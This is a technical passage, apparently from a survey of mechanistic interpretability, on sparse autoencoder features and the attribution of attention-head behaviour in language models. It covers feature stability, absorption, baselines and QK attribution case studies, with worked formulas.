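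Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, the size of the mean relative to the size of the variation. In a sample of 100,000 activations, the predicted share of features that can never rise above zero at the start of training is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-4.26 / \gamma\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is close to zero for $\gamma = 1$ but about 39% for $\gamma = 15$, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The ranking of 454 layers by $\gamma$ closely matched their ranking by dead features, with a correlation of 0.82 for features that never rise above zero and 0.89 for those that never reach the top $k$.

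Subtracting the mean before training solves this problem. In AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. AuxK couldn't do the same in the worst cases because the SAE still had to learn the offset, which takes a very long time when $\gamma$ is high.

This is probably not the main reason for dead features in attention SAEs. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without any dead features for a middle layer of every language model they tried, and their worst cases were protein and vision models. Wang, Ge and colleagues also subtracted the mean before measuring effective rank, so an offset can't explain the low rank they found. Still, there is little reason to skip subtracting the mean, since it takes almost no computation.

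Even when activations are centred, features can stay dead if most of the variation lies along a few directions, because features that point elsewhere never reach the top $k$. Simon and colleagues found this in a few layers, mostly of protein and genomic models, and fixed it by rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction. The same thing may happen in attention outputs, although they didn't test that.

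### SAEs that are already available

Many researchers don't need to train their own SAEs. Kissane and colleagues have released attention SAEs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Gemma Scope (2024) includes attention SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope (2024) includes them for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2 came out in 2025.

The suites differ in where they measure attention. Gemma Scope uses the joined $z$ vectors, as Kissane and colleagues do, so researchers can see each head's part of a feature. Llama Scope uses the layer's final output, and its attention SAEs have many dead features, as the output's low effective rank would suggest. Some recent suites leave attention out. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters, but all its SAEs are trained on the residual stream.

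## Testing whether the learned features are the model's own

Training an SAE always produces features, whether or not the language model uses them. Many of those features will look meaningful to people, so high interpretability scores like those for GPT-2 Small don't prove that the model uses them. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that features are artefacts of the training method. Of the tests below, only the comparison with supervised features used attention heads. The others used MLP layers or the residual stream, so their results may not apply to mid-layer heads.

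### Training again with a different seed

If the features belong to the model, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two such SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features one to one to make the paired vectors as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

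Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run misses interpretable features. The overlap was smaller for larger SAEs and larger values of $k$. SAEs trained on the residual stream overlapped less than MLP ones in GPT-2 but not in Pythia.

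Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, and a typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42%, because the SAEs were half the size and only the decoder vectors had to match.

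The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they fire.

The unstable features from one run span nearly the same subspace as those from another, so they aren't simply noise. If several true features lie in one plane, each SAE may find the plane but learn different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features in general position and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 had only about a 25% chance of being recovered. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

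Neither paper tested attention outputs. Since those outputs vary along fewer dimensions than the residual stream, features learned from them may be less stable, but this is a guess.

Stability also isn't enough to make an SAE good. At nearly the same L0, SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%) but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

### Changing the size of the SAE

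Bricken and colleagues suspected that larger SAEs mostly divide the same concepts more finely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using eight SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the added feature duplicated it.

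Larger SAEs had both kinds of feature. The 1,536-feature SAE had 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information altogether.

Larger SAEs can also merge concepts that the model may represent separately. Suppose the model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours them.

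To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for science, fame, astronomy, electricity, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's components picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the first SAE's decoder directions, so the breakdowns are far from complete.

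Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a complete set of indivisible features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Feature absorption

Feature splitting can be harmless. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect the letter can use both. But in feature absorption, a general feature stays off on some tokens where it should be active, because a more specific feature activates instead.

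The main example comes from an SAE on the residual stream at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on the token "short", even though the model can still name the word's first letter and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the residual stream) detects it. The SAE instead activates feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short". Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction.

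Ablating feature 1085 damaged the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and ablated what was left, the second ablation had no significant effect. Feature 1085 had therefore been supplying the letter information along with the word.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose the activation for the token is $p + c$. An SAE can reconstruct it exactly in two ways:

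$$1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c \quad \text{(penalty } 2\lambda\text{)}, \qquad \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{(penalty } 1.41\lambda\text{)}$$

The second solution has a lower penalty and only one active feature. It requires the "starts with S" feature to stay off for this word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the letter information to the final token. Their evidence all comes from the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their MLP SAEs, but they caution that the measure may not suit MLPs.

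### Random models and random features

A randomly initialised model has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it can't find learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies of the models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and then used it to predict where the feature would fire.

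In the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for random weights as for trained ones. Their accuracy fell to near chance only in a control where every token received a new random embedding each time it appeared. A random network preserves enough of the structure in text for an SAE to find features that are easy to describe.

In trained models, however, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Retraining the SAEs also distinguishes trained models from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 had few features that were stable across retraining, even though many of the features were easy to describe.

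In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. In their strongest baseline, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this constraint lowered the explained variance only from 0.85 to 0.79 and an automated interpretability score from 0.90 to 0.88. The baseline also matched normal SAEs at changing one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, while leaving other facts intact.

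However, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so the baseline is not really random. Training the directions clearly helps, since freezing them completely reduced explained variance to 0.58 and the fact-editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

SAEs with frozen directions and trained SAEs both scored 0.70 on a common test in which researchers classify texts using a single feature. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Shi and colleagues point out that the gap widens to between 3.0% and 7.9% of the trained score when the classifier can use five features, and that frozen SAEs do markedly worse at editing the IOI circuit, where the activations come from attention heads.

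Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with a realistic mix of common and rare features. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. One of them, TopK, recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs".

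### Comparing with supervised features

In a well-studied task, researchers can build features from labels and see whether an SAE does as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for attention heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit. They labelled each prompt with the name to output (IO), the repeated name (S) and which of the two came first (Pos). The feature for a label is the head's average activation on prompts with that label, minus its overall average:

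$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Adding the three features for a prompt to the overall average approximates the activation:

$$a \approx \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

The researchers compared these features with SAE features in three ways:

- They replaced the activations of a group of heads with the reconstructions and checked whether the model could still do the task. They also removed the reconstructions and kept only the average and the error.
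- They edited one label, for example by replacing the features for "Mary" with those for another name, and checked whether the model behaved as if the prompt had changed.
- They checked whether the apparent meanings of features agreed with their effects.

Some SAEs trained only on IOI prompts, including TopK SAEs, worked about as well as the supervised features for editing the labels. SAEs trained on ordinary web text also had interpretable features for the task, but the task-specific SAEs gave the strongest editing results. Released SAEs, such as those of Kissane and colleagues, are trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs tend to split one intuitive concept into many features.

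This comparison only requires the SAE to find directions that work as well as the researchers' directions, even if they aren't the same ones. However, the comparison depends on knowing the right labels in advance, which takes a lot of work for each new task.

### Linear probes and practical tasks

If SAE features are good units, they should also help with practical tasks such as detecting a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features from the residual stream didn't outperform logistic regression on the model's activations across 113 classification tasks. Shi and colleagues report that probes on SAE features do worse on average under all the conditions tested, though they do better on some datasets. They also report that adding these probes to other methods doesn't consistently help.

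Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar experience in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the residual stream worked very well, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, while probes on SAE features generalised worse. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

These results show that SAEs are often the wrong tool when labelled examples are available. The results are less informative about whether the learned features are the model's own. A linear probe can use any direction in the activation, whereas a probe on a few SAE features depends on the SAE having isolated the concept, which absorption or reconstruction error can prevent.

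### Transcoder features and neurons

Learned features can also be compared with MLP neurons, which are definitely part of the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations.

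In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of transcoder features in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Because they fired often, they accounted for 58% and 83% of feature activations, respectively. They were rare in early layers and became common about halfway through the model.

They were also the features most likely to survive retraining. These are the numbers for transcoders trained with two seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

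| Transcoder size | Features found with both seeds | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger little more than doubled the number of reproducible features. Even the largest transcoder found only about as many as the layer has signed neurons (20,480).

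A transcoder can also produce the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. Anthropic researchers showed this in 2025 with a toy model that calculates absolute values, where a transcoder memorised a frequently repeated input. Suppose a layer outputs the absolute value of each of two numbers, and the input (1, 1) is very common. A transcoder can handle that input with one active feature instead of two, using encoder vector (0.5, 0.5) and decoder vector (1, 1). Its output for (1, 1) is correct. But if the first number rises to 1.2, the layer outputs (1.2, 1) and the transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.1).

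Comparing Jacobians can expose the problem. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone had the same similarity, while all the other features together had about 0.05.

This is strong evidence against treating every transcoder feature as a step in the model's computation, but Jacobians measure only the effects of small changes. The other features can still be useful for describing what is present. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

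The same comparison isn't possible for an attention head. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, which makes it a distinct unit. A head's $z$ has no such units, because rotating it and adjusting the value and output matrices to match would leave the model unchanged.

### Activation scores and causal effects

A feature can be stable, easy to interpret and active whenever a behaviour occurs, yet have no effect on it. Suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal, and later layers use only the second. The first predicts the output as well as the second does, but changing it alone has no effect on the output.

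Researchers often select SAE features by scoring how closely their activations vary with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares these scores with estimates of how much changing each feature affects the output, calculated from the gradient as in attribution patching. The study used residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B.

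In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 34.9% to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd changed the activation only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 40.3%, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. The researchers chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the broader results support the same conclusion.

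When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear probe was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It read only the final token, so it predicted no change for the many features that had a real effect but were active only at earlier tokens.

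The gradient was accurate for small changes to a feature and usually still useful for changes as large as the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that size it was badly wrong for most features. As with important heads, important features therefore still need an exact check.

### Features as hypotheses

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these results. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues think SAEs may remain useful even without a unique set of features. Guo and colleagues still recommend activation scores for finding candidates.

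SAEs are arguably useful as a source of hypotheses even if their features are neither complete nor unique. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE can suggest one that nobody was looking for. If a feature suggests that a mid-layer head carries the position of a repeated name, researchers can test this by changing the name's position in the prompt and patching the head. The result doesn't depend on whether another SAE would have found the same feature.

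This defence works for claims that something is present, but not for claims that something is absent. Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it would never lie. An SAE can't support that conclusion if it misses interpretable features, or if its general features unexpectedly fail to activate in some cases.

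## Linking features to heads: what a head writes and why it attends

A feature from an attention SAE belongs to a whole layer, so researchers need to identify which heads wrote it before they can test it with a patch. To explain the behaviour, they also need to know why those heads attended where they did. Identifying the heads mostly requires adding up linear contributions. Explaining their attention is harder, because an attention score is a product of two activations, which a softmax then normalizes against other scores.

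### Which heads write a feature

In the attention SAEs of Kissane and colleagues, each feature's direction $d_i$ has one slice per head. Their weight-based head attribution compares the lengths of the slices:

$$\text{share}_{i,h} = \frac{\|d_{i,h}\|}{\sum_{h'} \|d_{i,h'}\|}$$

Suppose a layer has three heads, and a feature's slices have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The lengths add up to 1.4, so the shares are 57%, 43% and 0%.

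The calculation needs only the trained SAE, not any text, so researchers can rank all of a layer's features for each head. Kissane and colleagues used this ranking to pick ten features per head to inspect in GPT-2 Small.

The shares are the same for every prompt, but the heads' real contributions vary. If the first head in the example attends to a token that carries nothing relevant, the second may write the whole feature. For this reason, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues note in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, that attention SAE features have no fixed assignment to heads. The shares also leave out the output matrix $W_O$, so a head with a long slice may write little to the residual stream if $W_O$ shrinks that direction.

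### Which tokens a feature comes from

Direct feature attribution measures the contributions on one prompt. The SAE computes a feature's activation from the dot product of the joined $z$ with an encoder vector $w_i$, which also has one slice per head. Each head's $z$ is itself a weighted sum of value vectors, so the calculation splits by head $h$ and by source token $j$. At position $t$:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_h \sum_{j \le t} A^h_{tj}\,\left(w_{i,h} \cdot v^h_j\right) + c_i\right)$$

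Here $c_i$ collects the SAE's constant offsets. The next table gives made-up contributions for two heads and two source tokens:

| | First token | Second token | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Total for the token | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

If $c_i$ is −1.0, the feature's activation is 1.6. The contributions are additive only before the ReLU. Without head A, the sum would be 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and the feature would be off. Without head B, the activation would fall to 0.7, a loss of more than half, although B supplies only about a third of the 2.6.

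Direct feature attribution takes the attention weights as given, so it shows where a head got its information but not why it attended there. The information at the source token may also have come from another token. In the Zambian example, a mid-layer head attended to the word "a", where an earlier head had written features about Zambia, so an attribution to "a" alone would be hard to understand.

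Kissane and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure on the residual stream at the source token, splitting it into contributions from earlier heads and earlier attention features. Every step is linear as long as the attention weights and the layer normalisation scale are held fixed. Their tool follows only paths from attention layer to attention layer, because an MLP's activation function is nonlinear.

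### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

To explain why a head attended to a token, researchers can apply the same idea to the score. They need an SAE trained on the residual stream that the head reads. It splits the stream at the query position $i$ and the key position $j$ into features, a constant offset $b$ and an error:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a d_a + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c g_c d_c + b + \varepsilon_j$$

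Substituting both into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \Big( \sum_{a,c} f_a g_c\, d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c + \sum_c g_c\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_c + \sum_a f_a\, d_a^\top W_{QK}\, b + b^\top W_{QK}\, b \Big) + \text{error terms}$$

This is QK attribution. Each term in the first sum pairs one query feature with one key feature. Suppose the two features have activations of 4 and 5, and $d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c$ is 0.8. In a head with 64 dimensions, the pair adds 4 × 5 × 0.8 / 8 = 2 to the score. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 such pairs, and researchers usually read only the largest.

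The second sum pairs the query's constant offset with key features. It describes what the head tends to attend to regardless of what is at the query position. The next two terms don't depend on what is at the key position, so they add the same amount to every score and, normalisation aside, don't affect where the head attends.

The error terms are all the products that involve $\varepsilon_i$ or $\varepsilon_j$. They can be large even with a good SAE. If an SAE misses 12% of the variance, as the better of the two Gemma-2-2B examples does, its typical error is about $\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$ times as long as the part of the activation that varies. The score contains two such errors, $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$.

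### Why scores alone do not explain attention

Suppose a head can attend to two keys, which score 3 and 1. The feature pair worth 2 contributes to the first.

| Change | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Remove the pair from the first key | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Add 2 to both keys | 5 and 3 | 0.88 and 0.12 |

A feature pair that adds 2 to the attention score of only one key accounts for the head's whole preference between the two keys. If the pair adds 2 to both scores, it has no effect on that preference, yet it would still top a list of the largest terms for either key.

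Kamath and colleagues developed QK attribution for their July 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They can calculate the terms for every key, including negative terms that reduce attention to that key. But they have no automatic way to find the terms that matter for the competition between keys, so someone has to look through them.

A partial solution is to compare each key with its rivals. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, use a quantity called relative attention, which is a key's score minus the average score of the other keys:

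$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j' \ne j} s_{ij'}$$

Here $m$ is the number of keys. Relative attention splits into feature pairs as the score does, and a pair that adds the same amount to every key's score drops out. Relative attention fully determines the attention weights only when there are two keys. With three, a key that scores 3 has a relative attention of 2 whether the other two keys score 1 and 1 or 3 and −1, but it gets 79% of the attention in the first case and 50% in the second.

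### Head loadings

QK attribution produces a separate list for every head and every pair of positions, so researchers also have to choose which heads are worth explaining. Kamath and colleagues choose them with attribution graphs. A graph's nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones. Their earlier graphs froze the attention patterns and summed the contributions of all heads, so they didn't show which heads carried an edge or why those heads attended where they did.

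Splitting an edge by head is difficult if its two features are several layers apart, because the information can pass through one head after another. Four layers of 12 heads, each of which the information can also bypass, allow 13⁴ = 28,561 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so that no route contains more than one head. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$, the head loading of $h$ is

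$$f_s\, f_t\, \left(d_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, d_s\right) A^h_{ij}$$

A head therefore has a high loading only if it attends from $i$ to $j$ and its OV circuit turns the source direction into something like the target direction. The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and whatever the residual stream carries forward unchanged.

With this choice, the graphs use gradients through the MLP layers, whereas graphs based on transcoders have linear connections there. An explanation of an MLP step may therefore hold only for the prompt being studied. The researchers also tried SAEs on the attention outputs and multi-token transcoders, which imitate attention layers, but the errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs.

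### "Aunt Sally"

When a short text mentions an Aunt Sally and ends after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the older graph, the main edge ran directly from features for "Sally" at the first mention to the output "Sally", which only confirms that the model copied the name.

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find that a small set of heads carried this edge. These heads' attention scores combined one component that was higher for names in general and another that was higher for names of aunts and uncles.

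To test this, the researchers scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the heads with high loadings computed their attention scores. They left the heads' values unchanged, so any head that still attended to "Sally" could still copy it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

They had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to do this. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough. They attribute this to self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" once the original heads stop, but they left a closer study for later. Someone who steered only the few heads with the highest loadings, without freezing the others, might have wrongly concluded that the feature didn't matter.

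In the textbook account of induction, an earlier head also records at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues found such heads, but most of the heads' attention score came from "first name" features at "Sally" matching "title before a name" features at "Aunt", so the heads weren't simply attending one position back. The title features are also active on words like "Mr." The researchers didn't examine the effect of position, which probably matters when a text contains several names with titles.

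A longer prompt shows that one attention score can have several independent causes. When the prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the query matched features for "token after Mary" at the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. This pattern requires at least two directions on both the query and key sides.

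Other induction heads match something looser than a repeated word. In a poem, one such head attends from the word "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues ran QK attribution on this head and found features for an "ea" sound at the end of a line.

### Opposites and multiple choice

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" (large) when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). Kamath and colleagues suspected that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite, and they found that a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". When they suppressed features for "opposite" on the query side, the model began giving synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

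The multiple-choice example was a question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The older graph again showed little more than the model copying "B" from the token "B". QK attribution showed that the heads responsible matched a "correct answer" feature at the tokens of option B. Part of the match came from the query's constant offset, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the context. Features indicating that a multiple-choice answer was due strengthened this tendency.

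The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B's tokens, and then by also adding it to the tokens of A or C. They report that these tests supported the mechanism, but they did not fully explain how the model decides that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" feature drew on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error terms hid the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace it further.

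### Heads that check an answer

The model outputs "Yes" when asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected it to determine the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

Instead, the "Yes" traced back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received their input from the token "banana", and the source features there gave no clue as to why the outcomes differed. The heads that carried the information were different, though. One group, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the edge in the yellow case, and another group, discordance heads, carried it in the red case:

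| Feature pair | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" at the query, "banana" at the key | Raises it | Lowers it |
| "Red" at the query, "banana" at the key | Lowers it | Raises it |

The comparison therefore takes place in the QK circuits. Each group's OV circuit then writes its own verdict.

On the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature to the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads required a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. This may be because the model accepts a statement only if several checks succeed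 and rejects it if any one fails.

The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At the "23", a feature for numbers that go up in steps of 5 raised the concordance heads' score when paired with "5" and lowered it when paired with "6". Again, there was no clear sign that the model had calculated the sum first. The researchers could also see a difference between the groups without using features, because the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. Roughly, a direction with a positive eigenvalue raises the score when it is present on both the query and key sides, and one with a negative eigenvalue lowers it.

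Of these cases, this one best supports explaining attention patterns, because a graph that froze them would miss the comparison. The evidence still comes from a handful of prompts in one model. The interventions show that these features can control these heads, but not how often the model relies on them when it judges other statements, or what such heads do on ordinary text.

### Choosing the features in advance

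QK attribution needs a trained SAE and inherits its errors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without one, but have to decide beforehand which feature to look for. They collect a head's query $q$ together with keys $k$ that match it on the feature and keys that don't, keeping everything else as similar as they can. They then subtract the average products:

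$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys, and shows how many there are.

In Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers studied heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a named category, such as fruits. Each of five categories needed only one query direction and one key direction. Swapping the parts of two items' keys that lie along the five key directions, such as those of a fruit and an animal, moved much more attention from one item to the other than swapping a random five-dimensional part. Some attention didn't move, so the heads also use something that the five directions miss.

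The same study also used prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds, for example, the jam. The heads that found the box used both the object's place in the order, which occupied two or three dimensions, and its identity, which occupied nine or ten. Swapping either part alone moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it.

Since the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues can report how much of it comes from order, from identity and from neither. In one example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part favoured another. The final attention pattern would probably have hidden this mistake. The split isn't unique if the two subspaces overlap, because the shared part counts towards whichever one the researchers remove first.

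### Singular vectors

Franco and colleagues take their candidate features from the head's own weights. Any QK matrix has a singular value decomposition, which splits the score into a short list of terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

In GPT-2 Small, each head has at most 64 terms, however many features are active. The decomposition needs no training and has no error term. But the terms are useful as an explanation only if the singular vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ align with features, and it isn't obvious that they should.

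The researchers tested this in a small model that compresses 20 features into 10 dimensions, with one head that has to attend whenever one particular feature is in the query and another is in the key. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the two features. They proved that the match is exact in such a case if the model's features spread evenly in all directions. Real features aren't spread evenly, but in a variant with features nearly as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75.

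Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested whether a few terms account for most of a head's relative attention, as they should if singular vectors match features. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough for heads in the IOI circuit. The sparsity disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. Some of the largest contributions came from the smallest singular values, so keeping only the matrix's top few singular vectors would miss them.

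The count of one to four is probably too low. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the relative attention, so it leaves out terms that cancel. If the terms are 3, 2, −1 and −1, the total is 3 and the first term reaches it alone, although all four affect the result. Singular vectors are also perpendicular, so a head that uses more features than it has dimensions can't have a separate pair of vectors for each feature. When this happened in the small model, some features shared a direction.

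### Reading feature pairs from the weights

The product $d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c$ in QK attribution depends only on the weights and the SAE, so researchers can calculate it for all pairs of features without running the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) did this for residual-stream SAEs in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, pairing each layer's features with the next layer's heads. They then applied a softmax over the whole list of key features, as if each feature were a token the head could attend to.

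A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, the ten key features it attends to most receive more than 95% of its simulated attention. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features are query specialists, compared with only 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention from each of the ten query features that attend to it most. Hubs make up 6% of features in Gemma and 0.9% in Llama.

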